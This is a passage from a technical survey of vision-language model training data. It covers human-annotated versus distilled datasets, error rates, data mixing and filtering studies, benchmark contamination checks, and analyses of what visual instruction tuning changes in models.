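Deitke and colleagues object to this dependence on other companies' models. They argue that open VLMs trained on data such as ShareGPT4V are effectively distillations of closed ones, which leaves researchers without knowing how to build a good VLM from scratch. For their own model, Molmo, they collected the PixMo datasets without using outside VLMs.

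People who type image descriptions tend to mention a few prominent objects and stop. Typing long descriptions takes time, and some workers may paste in text from a VLM. The team therefore asked annotators to describe the images aloud. At first, three annotators each spoke for at least 60 seconds per image. Later, one annotator spoke for at least 90 seconds, which was more efficient and did not lower quality. The recordings also served as evidence that a person had supplied the description.

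Software transcribed the speech, and a language model tidied up the transcripts or merged several into one caption. The captions average 196 words, compared with 11 for COCO's. The dataset covers 712,000 images, so even at one minute per image it required almost 12,000 hours of talking. Molmo was pretrained on these captions before SFT.

The questions and answers for SFT needed a different procedure. An annotator chose an image and wrote a question. A text-recognition program and a captioning model trained on the spoken descriptions turned the image into text, and a language model answered from that text alone. The annotator could accept the answer or explain what was wrong and ask for a revision, as many times as needed. This produced 162,000 question-answer pairs about 73,000 images.

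Like LLaVA's teacher, the answering model was given a description instead of the picture. But an annotator checked each answer against the picture before it went into the training set. The accuracy of the answers still depends on the annotator's care and knowledge. An annotator can spot a wrong color at once but may accept a wrong claim about an unfamiliar building.

In the 2024 comparisons, Molmo's largest version had the highest score on academic benchmarks and came second to OpenAI's GPT-4o in a large human evaluation. Evidently, a VLM could be competitive at that time without training on another VLM's answers. The result can't be credited to human descriptions alone, because Molmo's fine-tuning also used synthetic images and converted academic datasets. Molmo2 later extended the family to video.

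### How many answers are wrong

Du, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes for Good Visual Instructions?*, measured the error rate in three synthetic datasets. One was the reasoning part of LLaVA's data. Another was LRV, a collection with a wide variety of tasks. The third was their own ComVint, for which GPT-4 wrote questions from captions and object lists and then made them harder. Three of the paper's authors checked 100 random examples from each dataset and judged questions and answers separately:

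| Dataset | Correct questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA reasoning | 90% | 86% |
| ComVint | 88% | 84% |
| LRV | 88% | 65% |

The three raters agreed almost completely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. This measure corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters always agree. Some caution is warranted because the raters were judging their own dataset alongside its competitors, though they rated their own slightly below LLaVA's.

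A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. In the sample of LLaVA's reasoning answers, 14% were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 22%. That would be roughly 6,500 to 17,000 wrong answers in the full set of 77,000. The two-point gap between LLaVA and ComVint could easily be chance, but the gap to LRV is too large to be chance.

ComVint's 16% is striking because ChatGPT had already checked the data and discarded examples that contradicted the image annotations. It compared text with text, so it could miss errors about anything the annotations left out.

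*Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) introduced Docmatix, a large set of questions about documents, and used it to train the VLM Idefics3-8B. Wiedmann and colleagues report that about 15% of Docmatix's question-answer pairs were filtered out as hallucinated or unanswerable. That figure measures only what the filter caught, and the share of errors among the remaining pairs could be higher or lower than 15%.

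Guo and colleagues tested their filter by comparing its judgments with those of three people on 60 examples. The people had an average pairwise kappa of 0.55, only moderate agreement. When the model took the place of one of them, its average kappa with the other two was 0.64. The filter was about as consistent with people as they were with each other, at least on this small sample. But matching people's judgments doesn't guarantee accurate data if people often disagree about whether an answer is good.

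Training data with fewer errors doesn't always produce a better model. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on each dataset, LRV gave the highest score on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test of image understanding, despite its many wrong answers. Fine-tuning BLIP-2 on the same data cut its perception score on MME from 1,151 to 643. Du and colleagues attribute LRV's success on SEED-Bench to its variety of tasks and formats. When a benchmark uses a format the model saw in training, a high score can hide many errors in the training data.

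### What the student inherits

A teacher's regular mistakes matter more than its occasional slips, and when all the demonstrations come from one teacher, nothing in the data outweighs them.

A student model easily picks up its teacher's style. Chen and colleagues show captions by GPT-4V and by their student model for a photograph of a young baseball player, which was not in the student's training data. GPT-4V wrote that the presence of the spectators "adds a sense of anticipation and excitement to the scene". The student's caption describes the spectators in exactly the same words. It also mentions the intensity in the player's eyes, an embellishment absent from GPT-4V's caption. This student then wrote the 1.2 million captions for pretraining, so its style became part of the next model's training data.

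A teacher model's blind spots are hard to detect, because a teacher that misreads a chart may also accept the misreading when it checks the answer. Guo and colleagues compared rewriting models of different sizes on 500,000 examples. Rewriters with about 7 billion parameters were as useful as far larger ones for knowledge and reasoning questions. For charts and documents, however, the small rewriters' answers were worse training data than the original short answers, while the large rewriters' answers were modestly better. Rewriting can therefore damage good data when the teacher can't read the image well enough.

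However, a student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. MAmmoTH-VL-8B, trained on the rewritten data, has about a tenth as many parameters as InternVL2-76B, its main teacher. It scored lower on most of the benchmarks they share, including MMMU (50.8 against 58.2), but higher on MathVista, a set of math problems with images (67.6 against 65.5). The student was built on a different language model, and its training data included original answers that the teacher had not written.

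## Choosing, filtering and mixing the training data

After gathering a few hundred datasets, a developer has to decide how often the model will train on each one and which examples to leave out. The training loss is an average over the sampled examples, so the model improves most at the tasks that are most common in the mixture and may never learn a task that the mixture lacks.

### How often to draw from each dataset

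The simplest way to mix datasets is to pool them and draw examples at random, but large datasets then supply most of the examples. If one dataset has 1,000,000 examples and another has 10,000, about 99 of every 100 draws come from the large one, even if it repeats the same few questions about charts and the small one is the only source of handwriting.

InstructBLIP, the Salesforce model from 2023, combined about 1.6 million examples from about a dozen datasets by the count of Wiedmann and colleagues. Its developers drew from each dataset in proportion to the square root of its size. The general rule is

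$$p_d = \frac{n_d^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}}$$

where *n*<sub>d</sub> is the number of examples in dataset *d* and *p*<sub>d</sub> is the share of draws it receives. InstructBLIP's rule sets *α* to 0.5. For the two datasets above, a run of 1,010,000 draws works out as follows:

| Rule | Large dataset's share | Small dataset's share | Average uses of each small-set example |
|---|---|---|---|
| By size (*α* = 1) | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1 |
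| By square root (*α* = 0.5) | 90.9% | 9.1% | 9 |
| Equal shares (*α* = 0) | 50% | 50% | 50 |

The last column shows the drawback of balancing the datasets. A small dataset gains influence only through repetition, and a model that trains on the same answer fifty times may memorize it. Square-root sampling is a compromise between giving small datasets too little influence and repeating them too often.

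Counting examples can also mislead, because examples differ enormously in length. FineVision, the collection of 24.3 million samples that Wiedmann and colleagues converted from public datasets, has several components whose size depends on the unit. These shares come from adding up the counts in the paper's appendix:

| Part of FineVision | Share of samples | Share of question-answer turns | Share of answer tokens |
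|---|---|---|---|
| DoclingMatix (documents) | 5% | 12% | 32% |
| Objects365 questions (locating and counting objects) | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| PlotQA (charts) | 0.6% | 23% | 1% |
| Sixteen text-only datasets | 35% | 10% | 20% |

DoclingMatix has almost a third of the influence on training if a developer averages the loss over all tokens, but only a twentieth if every sample counts equally. The length weighting in the loss therefore acts as a second set of mixture weights, so a developer who tunes only the sampling rule controls only part of the mixture.

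### What a broad mixture is worth

Wiedmann and colleagues compared FineVision with three earlier open collections by training the same small VLM on each. The model had 460 million parameters, most of them in its language model. Every run lasted 20,000 steps with 512 packed sequences per step, which took about 20 hours on 32 H100 graphics processors. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Dataset | Samples | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Average score |
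|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 3.9 million | 268 | 87 | 35.9 |
| The Cauldron | 1.8 million | 324 | 129 | 38.9 |
| Cambrian-7M | 7.1 million | 360 | 153 | 44.6 |
| FineVision | 24.3 million | 359 | 183 | 49.6 |

The two middle columns measure the variety of the images. Wiedmann and colleagues turned each image into a vector with a network built to detect copies, then calculated how the vectors in a dataset vary. The eigenvalues *λ*<sub>i</sub> of their covariance matrix give the amount of variation along each independent direction. With *p*<sub>i</sub> as each direction's share of the total,

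$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad PR = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Effective rank and the participation ratio both equal the number of directions when the variation is evenly spread, and both fall when a few directions dominate. With two directions, a 50–50 split gives 2 on both measures, while a 90–10 split gives an effective rank of 1.38 and a participation ratio of 1.22. The participation ratio falls further when the data are imbalanced, as in a collection that covers hundreds of animals but consists mostly of cats and dogs.

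Dataset size alone doesn't explain the scores. LLaVA-OneVision has twice as many samples as The Cauldron but did worse. Ranking the datasets by participation ratio gives the same order as ranking them by score. But four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in many other ways, including their tasks and answer quality.

The fixed training length also favors the largest dataset. FineVision's model went through its data a little more than once, so models trained on the smaller collections must have repeated theirs several times. The FineVision model was behind for the first few thousand steps and moved ahead after roughly one pass. Wiedmann and colleagues attribute the slow start to tasks that the other collections lack. With a smaller training budget, the ranking could be different.

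One of those tasks is operating a computer or phone from a screenshot. ScreenSpot-V2 tests whether a model can find the right element on a screen. The model trained on FineVision scored 0.20, while two versions of SmolVLM2, one of about the same size and one with 2.2 billion parameters, scored zero. The team then trained all three models for one pass through a set of screen data. The FineVision model reached 0.48, the larger SmolVLM2 0.41 and the smaller one 0.24. FineVision already contained that set, so its model had a head start, though a broad mixture is meant to provide this kind of early exposure.

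### Test images among the training images

Benchmarks and training sets often draw on the same public pictures, so a high score can reflect memorization. Wiedmann and colleagues flagged every training image whose vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with that of any image in 66 benchmarks. They then removed the flagged images from each dataset and retrained all the models.

| Dataset | Images that match a test image | Points lost after removal | Score after removal |
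|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.15% | 2.7 | 33.2 |
| The Cauldron | 3.05% | 2.8 | 36.1 |
| Cambrian-7M | 2.29% | 3.7 | 40.9 |
| FineVision | 1.02% | 1.6 | 48.0 |

After subtracting the losses, FineVision leads Cambrian-7M by 7.1 points, up from 5.0, so leaked test images don't explain its lead. But its percentage of flagged images is low partly because the collection is so large. The flagged images make up about 1 percent of its 17.3 million, or roughly 176,000, which is more than in any of the other three collections. Wiedmann and colleagues left those images in the released collection because a matching image doesn't prove that the test question leaked.

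Their own examples show why. Two charts made from the same template with different numbers came out just above the threshold, while some hand drawings that should have matched fell just below it. The lost points are also ambiguous, because removing the images closest to a test removes both any memorized answers and the most relevant practice.

A stricter definition needs the text too. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *20/20 Vision Language Models*, remove a training example only if its image matches a test image and its text contains most of the test's question and answer. They break both texts into sequences of four words, *N*(*x*), and calculate

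$$C = \frac{|N(x_{\text{test}}) \cap N(x_{\text{train}})|}{|N(x_{\text{test}})|}$$

The team removed an example if image similarity was at least 0.95 and *C* was at least 0.8, with different thresholds for some benchmarks. They kept a familiar photograph with a new question, because the model can learn something from it. They also kept repeated questions such as "What is the title of this chart?" when the chart was different. Some tests, such as those that ask for the position of an object, have too little text to compare, so the team compared only the images and raised the threshold to 0.995.

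Across 62 evaluations, this procedure removed 0.19% of the training examples. That is far below the 1% to 3% in the table above, but the figures come from different corpora and definitions of a leak. Neither check can find test material that the language model was trained on before it received any images.

### Why quality scores failed as filters

FineVision's developers also tried to improve the collection by removing weak examples. They used two Qwen models to rate all 89 million question-answer turns from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether the text is clean (formatting), whether the answer responds to the question (relevance), whether answering the question requires an image (visual dependency), and whether the image contains what the question is about (image-question correspondence).

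Wiedmann and colleagues trained models only on turns that scored above a cutoff, first on each of four criteria separately and then on all four together. Filtering generally did not improve the models, and when the criteria were combined, the model trained on the full dataset performed best.

One reason may lie in the rating prompts, which the paper reprints. The judge rated formatting and relevance from the question and answer without seeing the image, and the prompts for the two visual criteria include the question but not the answer. None of the four ratings therefore tests whether the answer matches the image, so an answer that confidently misreads a chart could get top marks. The formatting rating also did little to distinguish between turns, because 97.2% of them scored 4 or 5.

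The visual ratings are also flawed as filters because they tend to move in opposite directions. Captioning and general questions score high on visual dependency and low on correspondence, while charts and tables do the reverse. Mathematics scores comparatively low on everything. Requiring high scores on all four criteria therefore removes much of the data in some subjects, along with any bad examples. This fits the team's observation that preserving breadth worked better than aggressive filtering.

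Wiedmann and colleagues conclude only that these particular scores are poor filters. They cite other projects that gained from more targeted selection, and published the ratings so that others could try different uses.

### Curation with the model held fixed

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, got a result much more favorable to intervention. Joshi and colleagues at the company started with about 10 million single-image examples from MAmmoTH-VL, the instruction dataset that open models had largely rewritten into longer answers. They trained one set of models on this raw data and another on a curated version. Models of the same size had the same architecture and training recipe, and each trained on 25 billion tokens. The team ran each configuration with three random seeds.

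They call this stage pretraining and report that they ran no SFT. But the baseline corpus consists of instructions and answers, and the models learn to predict text from it in a single stage, so the study is still good evidence about instruction data.

The team curated the data in four ways. It removed duplicates, which are common in MAmmoTH-VL because it merges many overlapping datasets. It adjusted the mixture to cover subjects more evenly and to match the target skills. It filtered out malformed or uninformative examples, using signals from both image and text. It also added synthetic examples, some for general coverage and some for chosen tasks.

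At roughly 2 billion parameters, the average score over 20 public benchmarks rose by 11.7 points. The team had used the formats of 11 of these benchmarks to guide its synthetic data and mixture, but not those of the other nine.

| Benchmarks | Raw data | Curated data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 53.8 | 65.5 | 11.7 |
| 11 that the curation targeted | 55.1 | 70.5 | 15.4 |
| The same, without 4 grounding tests | 68.8 | 73.6 | 4.8 |
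| 9 that it did not target | 52.2 | 59.4 | 7.2 |

Grounding means locating the object that a phrase describes, by drawing a box around it or pointing to it. The four grounding tests account for more than half of the total gain on the 20 benchmarks. The average improvement on the other 16 is about 6 points.

Curation improved grounding, at least on these tests. On three RefCOCO test sets, the center of the raw-data model's box fell in the right region 70% of the time, but only 15% of its boxes overlapped the correct one by 70% or more. (Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.) For the curated model, the figures were 91% and 70%. More parameters didn't solve the problem. On the RefCOCO benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on raw data scored below the 1-billion-parameter one. The raw mixture probably had too little suitable grounding data, and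 the curation supplied it.

The gain on the nine untargeted tests is similarly concentrated. Three tests of object position or depth account for roughly four fifths of it. Scores on those three rose by 13 to 20.5 points, while scores on the other six rose by an average of about 2. Joshi and colleagues call a benchmark untargeted if it didn't shape their decisions, but it can still test a skill close to one tested by a benchmark that did. For example, training a model to draw boxes may well help it answer questions about where things are.

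Even so, the advantage held at every model size tested. It was 13.0 points at 1 billion parameters and 14.0 at 4 billion. The small model trained on curated data averaged 61.9, compared with 54.7 for the large model trained on raw data, and needed about a quarter of the computing power.

The paper also claims that curation makes training more reliable. On a second test suite covering nine skills, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 2.47 points to 0.82. Most of that drop again came from grounding, where the raw-data runs varied widely. Excluding grounding, the average deviation fell from about 1.0 to 0.7.

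Finally, the team looked at open-ended answers. AI agents proposed most of the comparisons, and people checked the reported cases. On 67 questions that required recognizing something specific, such as a brand or a bird species, the curated model did better on 44 and worse on none. On 15 questions about things absent from the picture, it did better on seven and worse on four. The first result is clear, but the second could easily be due to chance.

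### Why the two studies disagree about filtering

Wiedmann and colleagues found that filtering FineVision didn't help, while Joshi and colleagues at DatologyAI found that a procedure that included filtering helped a great deal. These results conflict less than they appear to. Wiedmann and colleagues varied only the rating cutoff and didn't replace the examples they removed. Joshi and colleagues compared the raw corpus with the full procedure, so the gain can't be attributed to the filter. Much of the gain was in grounding, where good examples were scarce, and removing bad ones is unlikely to fix that.

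The effect of filtering also depends on the starting data. Wiedmann and colleagues had already cleaned FineVision and merged overlapping datasets before they tested any filter, which left fewer obvious problems for a filter to remove. MAmmoTH-VL still contained many duplicates, and removing them lets a developer with a fixed token budget use those tokens for other data.

The filters also had different aims. DatologyAI tuned its filters to retain rare but useful examples rather than just raise the average rating, and FineVision's failed cutoffs suggest much the same approach. No one has yet tested DatologyAI's components one at a time on a corpus like FineVision. Until someone does, the stronger evidence is for identifying which skills the data covers poorly and filling those gaps.

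### How Qwen filters its instruction data

The Qwen team used only about 1.2 million SFT samples for Qwen3-VL. The model had already been trained on a wide variety of images and tasks before this stage, so the team could be selective. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists the filters they used.

The team filtered the requests before the answers. It used an earlier model, Qwen2.5-VL, to identify requests whose answers would be hard to verify, and discarded them. It also lightly reworded ambiguous instructions, removed web questions with little substance, and checked that the remaining ones were relevant and suitably difficult.

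Fixed rules caught answers that were repetitive, unfinished, badly formatted, off-topic or potentially harmful. Reward models then scored the remaining answers for correctness, completeness, clarity and helpfulness. For questions about images, they gave special weight to whether the answer interpreted the picture accurately, which FineVision's four ratings don't measure. However, the reward models come from the Qwen2.5-VL family, so they may score mistakes highly if this family tends to make them.

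Favoring verifiable requests makes the answers more trustworthy, but it probably leaves fewer examples of requests whose answers are hard to check. Advice about arranging the furniture in a photographed room, for example, is much harder to check than the total on a receipt.

The team prepared a separate dataset for the versions of Qwen3-VL that write out their reasoning. They favored problems that existing models often failed or needed long answers to solve, then removed responses that reached a wrong final answer or showed signs of guessing. To check whether visual math problems could be solved from the text alone, they ran a text-only Qwen3 model on each problem without the image and discarded every problem it solved.

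Suppose the text of a geometry problem gives the legs of a right triangle as 3 and 4 and asks for the hypotenuse. A VLM trained on this example can reach a low loss without using the diagram. Filtering out problems that a text-only model can solve should remove this problem but keep a version that gives the lengths only in the diagram.

This test is sensible, but it can misjudge whether a problem needs its picture. A text-only model may guess the right option in a multiple-choice problem that does need the picture, or fail a problem because the algebra is hard, even though the picture is redundant. The later section on faithfulness covers what a model does when it can answer from text alone.

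### How much text to include

Developers include text-only examples in multimodal training to preserve the language model's existing skills, which can weaken if every example contains an image. The next section covers this problem.

The share of text in the data varies with the purpose of the training stage. Qwen's general SFT data is one-third text, while its reasoning data has roughly equal numbers of text and visual samples. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* says the even split is meant to develop skills in a balanced way. It also says the team included Qwen3's reasoning data in pretraining because multimodal reasoning derives largely from reasoning in language. The team reports that the later distillation stage, which used only text, also improved reasoning on visual tasks.

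Text-only datasets make up 35% of FineVision's samples, nearly the same share as in Qwen's general set, but only a tenth of its question-answer turns and a fifth of its answer tokens. Half of those text samples, 4.2 million, come from OpenOrca. So two developers who both report "one-third text" can be training on very different amounts of it.

Neither project's published data recipe establishes a best ratio, and the best ratio probably depends on the rest of the recipe. Qwen3-VL was also trained on text throughout the later pretraining stages, while the small model in the FineVision experiments was trained in a single stage. The Mage-VL experiment described earlier is an extreme case, since it used no visual SFT examples and depended on visual training outside SFT.

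### Selecting examples with a frozen model

A developer without enough computing power to train on a whole dataset needs a way to pick the most useful part. Many selection methods first train a helper model on the data, which uses some of the computing power they are meant to save. *Does the Question Really Matter?* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Conditional Verdict Shift (CVS), which needs no extra training. It has an existing VLM judge every example twice.

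The judge first receives the image, the question and the answer, and has to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is valid. CVS records the probability of each reply. The judge then receives the image and answer without the question, and CVS records the probabilities again. Two scores measure the change:

$$\text{CVS}_{\text{Yes}} = \log\frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid I, Q, A)}{P(\text{Yes} \mid I, A)}, \qquad \text{CVS}_{\text{No}} = \log\frac{P(\text{No} \mid I, Q, A)}{P(\text{No} \mid I, A)}$$

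Here *I* is the image, *Q* the question and *A* the answer. The method keeps an example if the question makes "Yes" more likely and "No" less likely, that is, if the first score is positive and the second is negative. About 60% of the examples in the two tested datasets passed. CVS then selects from these in order of "Yes" score, lowest first, until it reaches the target number of examples.

Some invented probabilities for the garage photograph from LLaVA's data show how this works:

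| Question | Answer | P(Yes) without and with the question | CVS<sub>Yes</sub> | CVS<sub>No</sub> | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What type of vehicle is this? | A black SUV | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.41 | −1.39 | Passes |
| Is the vehicle black? | Yes | 0.30, 0.95 | 1.15 | −2.64 | Passes, but ranks lower |
| How many people are there? | A black SUV | 0.60, 0.05 | −2.48 | 0.86 | Fails |
| What type of vehicle is this? | A yellow bus | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.18 | −0.01 | Passes and ranks first |

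The filter works best in cases like the third row, where the answer fits the picture but not the question. The last row shows a flaw in the formulas, which measure only how much the question changes the judge's P(Yes). An answer with a P(Yes) near zero both with and without the question can still pass if the question raises it slightly. Setting a minimum P(Yes) would fix this flaw.

Sun and colleagues prefer low scores because they think a high score means the question's wording gives the answer away, making the example easy. Some high scores have a simpler explanation. A bare "Yes" means nothing without its question, so its score jumps when the judge receives the question, whether or not the picture matters. A full description makes sense by itself and scores lower. The ranking may therefore favor longer, self-contained answers. Unlike Qwen's filter, it also never removes the image, so it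 doesn't directly test whether a model needs the image.

CVS nonetheless performs well on Vision-Flan, a collection of 187 varied tasks. The team used Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with low-rank adaptation, and expressed scores across 12 benchmarks as a percentage of those after training on the full dataset. With 10% of the data, CVS reached 103.5%, compared with 95.3% for a random sample of the same size. With 15% of the data it reached 104.8%, but with 5% another method did better.

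Control experiments support choosing examples with low scores, whatever the reason it works. When Sun and colleagues selected the examples with the highest "Yes" scores, the model did worse than with random selection at 10% and 15%. Selecting those with the highest "No" scores gave even worse results. So some of Vision-Flan helped LLaVA-1.5 little, and the method could pick out more useful examples.

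The advantage depends on what is wrong with the data. The Cauldron contains many examples built from templates, so its main fault is repetition. When the team kept 30% or 50% of it, methods that group similar examples and thin out each group did slightly better than CVS, which scores every example separately and so can select many similar ones. However, CVS used less compute, taking 10.5 GPU-hours for The Cauldron, compared with 12.7 and 18.9 for two competitors that train a helper model.

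CVS helped a stronger model less. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on 10% of Vision-Flan, selecting the data with CVS only matched full-data training, at 100.1. Random selection scored 98.6, and 98.3 with only 5% of the data.

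## What instruction tuning changes in the model's behaviour

A higher score after fine-tuning can mean that a model understands images better, or only that it has learned to give the kind of answer that scores well on the test. LLaVA's early experiments show how hard it is to tell the two apart.

Liu and colleagues picked 30 COCO photographs at random and generated three questions about each: one conversational, one asking for a detailed description and one calling for reasoning. They then trained versions of LLaVA on different parts of its instruction data. Each score is a percentage of what text-only GPT-4 earned by answering from captions and bounding boxes:

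| Instruction data | Conversation | Description | Reasoning | All 90 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Descriptions and reasoning only | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| All three types | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |

Training on conversations alone raised the reasoning score from 18.5 to 84.9, even though the training data included no reasoning examples. The version trained without conversations also did better on conversational questions than the version trained only on conversations. Liu and colleagues infer that practice in reasoning also helps conversation. But perhaps any of the three data types teaches the model to address the question at a reasonable length, and this accounts for most of the score.

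GPT-4 also graded the answers using the same captions and boxes, rating each from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Because the lowest rating is 1, a useless answer would still score 12.5% if the reference answers averaged 8, so 21.5 is close to the lowest possible score.

GPT-4's ratings are consistent. On LLaVA's other test, which has 60 questions, grading the same answers three times gave a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and grading newly generated answers gave 2.0. The jump from 21.5 to 73.8 is therefore real, but the gap between 80.5 and 81.9 may be chance. However, if LLaVA called a suitcase red and no caption mentioned its color, GPT-4 could not check the claim. The test questions also came from the same procedure as the training data. The ablation shows that LLaVA learned to give the kind of answer GPT-4 rates highly, but it is much weaker evidence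 of how well LLaVA interprets images.

### Learning the form of an answer

InstructBLIP was trained on many short-answer research datasets. When a user asked about the taxi photograph, "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail," it replied only "yes".

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, trace this curtness to two causes. First, InstructBLIP's training prompts included formats such as "Q: … A: …", which don't indicate how long the answer should be. If one-word answers usually follow such prompts, the model gets a low loss by being brief, and it can then be just as brief in ordinary conversation. Second, InstructBLIP's developers left the language model unchanged during instruction tuning and trained only the module that passes it image features. That module may be too small to control answer length.

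For LLaVA-1.5, the team added a sentence to each short-answer question: "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." The model could then associate brevity with the request, much as Molmo later associated it with a dataset tag. The ablation used VQAv2, a large set of short questions and answers about photographs:

| Training data for the 7-billion-parameter model | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
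| LLaVA's original data | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| With VQAv2 added | 1,197.0 | 27.7 |
| With VQAv2 and the request for a short answer | 1,323.8 | 26.3 |

The request raised the score on MME, which consists of yes/no questions, by 127 points. The score on MM-Vet, which tests open conversation, fell by 1.4. The claim that the request protects conversation is therefore based on a set of example exchanges and isn't supported by the MM-Vet score.

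The 387 points from VQAv2 itself are also hard to interpret. The original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to any yes/no question because its training data had too few such questions. A model that learns to answer "no" when appropriate will score higher on MME, whether or not it perceives more in the picture.

The model had some control over the format of its answers before visual instruction tuning. After the first training stage, which changes only the connector, it described a man's shirt in a full sentence by default and shortened its answer to "Yellow" on request. Its language model, Vicuna, had already learned to follow such requests from text conversations.

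LLaVA-1.5 also followed format requests that were absent from its image training data. VizWiz, a collection of questions from visually impaired people about their own photographs, includes many that can't be answered from the photograph. Prompting the model to reply "Unanswerable" in such cases raised its accuracy on them from 11.1% to 67.8%.

LLaVA-1.5's visual instructions were all in English, yet it scored 63.6% on a Chinese version of the MMBench test. Qwen-VL-Chat, which had trained on Chinese visual instructions, scored 56.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute LLaVA-1.5's result partly to the multilingual text conversations in its training data.

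What a model learns in one response format does not always transfer to another. Liu and colleagues found that a model may name an object's color correctly when asked directly but get it wrong in a long description of the same picture.

### Style or ability

Researchers had already debated whether fine-tuning text-only models teaches them more than style. *LIMA* (2023), a study led by Meta, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter language model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and produced a capable assistant. It proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use when interacting with people.

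*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined smaller open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but targeted tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style and little of its factual accuracy or problem-solving ability.

Some multimodal results fit this view. LLaVA-1.5 kept more than 98% of its performance when trained on a random half of its data, and its MMBench score rose slightly, so much of the data was evidently redundant. But that half still contained more than 330,000 examples, far more than the thousand used to train LIMA.

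Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?*, ran a more demanding test by removing visual instructions, so that no training example asks a specific question about an image. Their method, ViFT, fine-tunes a VLM on image captions, which teach it to describe pictures, and on text-only instructions, which preserve the language model's ability to solve tasks.

After this training the model still can't combine the two skills reliably, so ViFT combines them when the user asks a question. The program runs the question through the model once with the image and once without, and records the hidden states, which are the vectors the model computes for each token at each layer. It then adds them:

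$$h'(v,q) = \alpha\, h(v,q) + \beta\, h(q)$$

Here *v* is the image and *q* is the question. With *α* at 1.0 and *β* at 0.1 or 0.15, the second term shifts the model slightly toward handling the task as it would in text. The combined vectors replace those of the question's tokens in the upper half of the layers, and the model then generates its answer.

| Model | LLaVA-Bench | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision |
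|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 81.0 | 58.3 | 31.0 | 18.1 |
| ViFT-7B | 82.2 | 49.2 | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| ViFT-7B with simple image questions | – | 55.4 | 35.4 | 20.5 |

LLaVA-Bench measures visual instruction following, and the other three tests use mathematical problems with images. ViFT matched a strong model trained on millions of visual instructions, but trailed it by nine points on MathVista, which includes many general questions about pictures. Adding a small set of simple image questions to ViFT's training closed most of that gap. It also lowered the MathVision score, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues attribute to the model's habit of answering briefly.

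ViFT shows that a VLM can follow visual instructions without having trained on any. The model learned to interpret images from captions and to reason from text instructions, and vectors added at inference combined the two skills. Without the vectors, its LLaVA-Bench score dropped from 82.2 to 59.1. In ordinary VLMs, visual instruction tuning combines these skills, which complicates the idea that such training supplies only style.

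ViFT still depends partly on visual instruction tuning. GPT-4V wrote some of its captions, and Qwen2-VL-7B, which was itself trained with visual instruction tuning, wrote those for tables, graphs and documents. ViFT's language model, Qwen2.5, is also newer than the language models in some competing systems, which may explain part of its lead in mathematics.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that visual instructions mainly teach "superficial styles". Their most direct evidence is a scaling test on MathVista, where conventional visual instructions raised the score quickly at first and then hardly at all, while ViFT kept improving with more data. But the instructions in this test came from three general-purpose synthetic datasets, whereas ViFT's captions covered charts and tables of the kind MathVista uses. A better-matched instruction set might also have kept raising the score.

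Part of a gain on a vision benchmark can come from training without images, which is another reason to distrust such gains. *Learning to See Before Seeing*, a 2025 study of what VLMs inherit from text, describes a "blind" first phase of instruction tuning, in which the model trains on the questions and answers with the images withheld. Ordinary visual instruction tuning follows. The blind phase raised later scores on vision benchmarks, which the study attributes to the model getting better at answering from what it already knew.

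DatologyAI's result from the previous section is evidence against this. Its curated data made a model's bounding boxes far more precise, which a change of style could not do.

### Where the network changes

If instruction tuning mostly connects pictures to skills the language model already has, the connection should be detectable inside the network. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) looked for it in seven open VLMs in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*. Most of the figures below come from three of these models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (released in 2025 and called OneVision from here on).

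A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers, 32 in the case of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Researchers intervened on tuned models in two ways to find out which layers use the image. Layer skipping carries the visual tokens unchanged past a block of layers and stops the text tokens from attending to them in those layers. Attention knockout lets the layers process the visual tokens as usual and blocks only the flow of information from image to text. It sets the attention score between each text token and each visual token to −∞, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero.

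When the first six layers were skipped for visual tokens, the models kept more than 90% of the benefit they got from the image on six benchmarks. Skipping every layer up to about the middle of the network removed the benefit. Skipping a five-layer block did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 12 in InternVL2 and layer 16 in OneVision. By contrast, skipping just a few early layers for a text-only prompt brought scores down almost to chance, probably because those layers assemble pieces of words into words and phrases, a step that visual tokens don't need.

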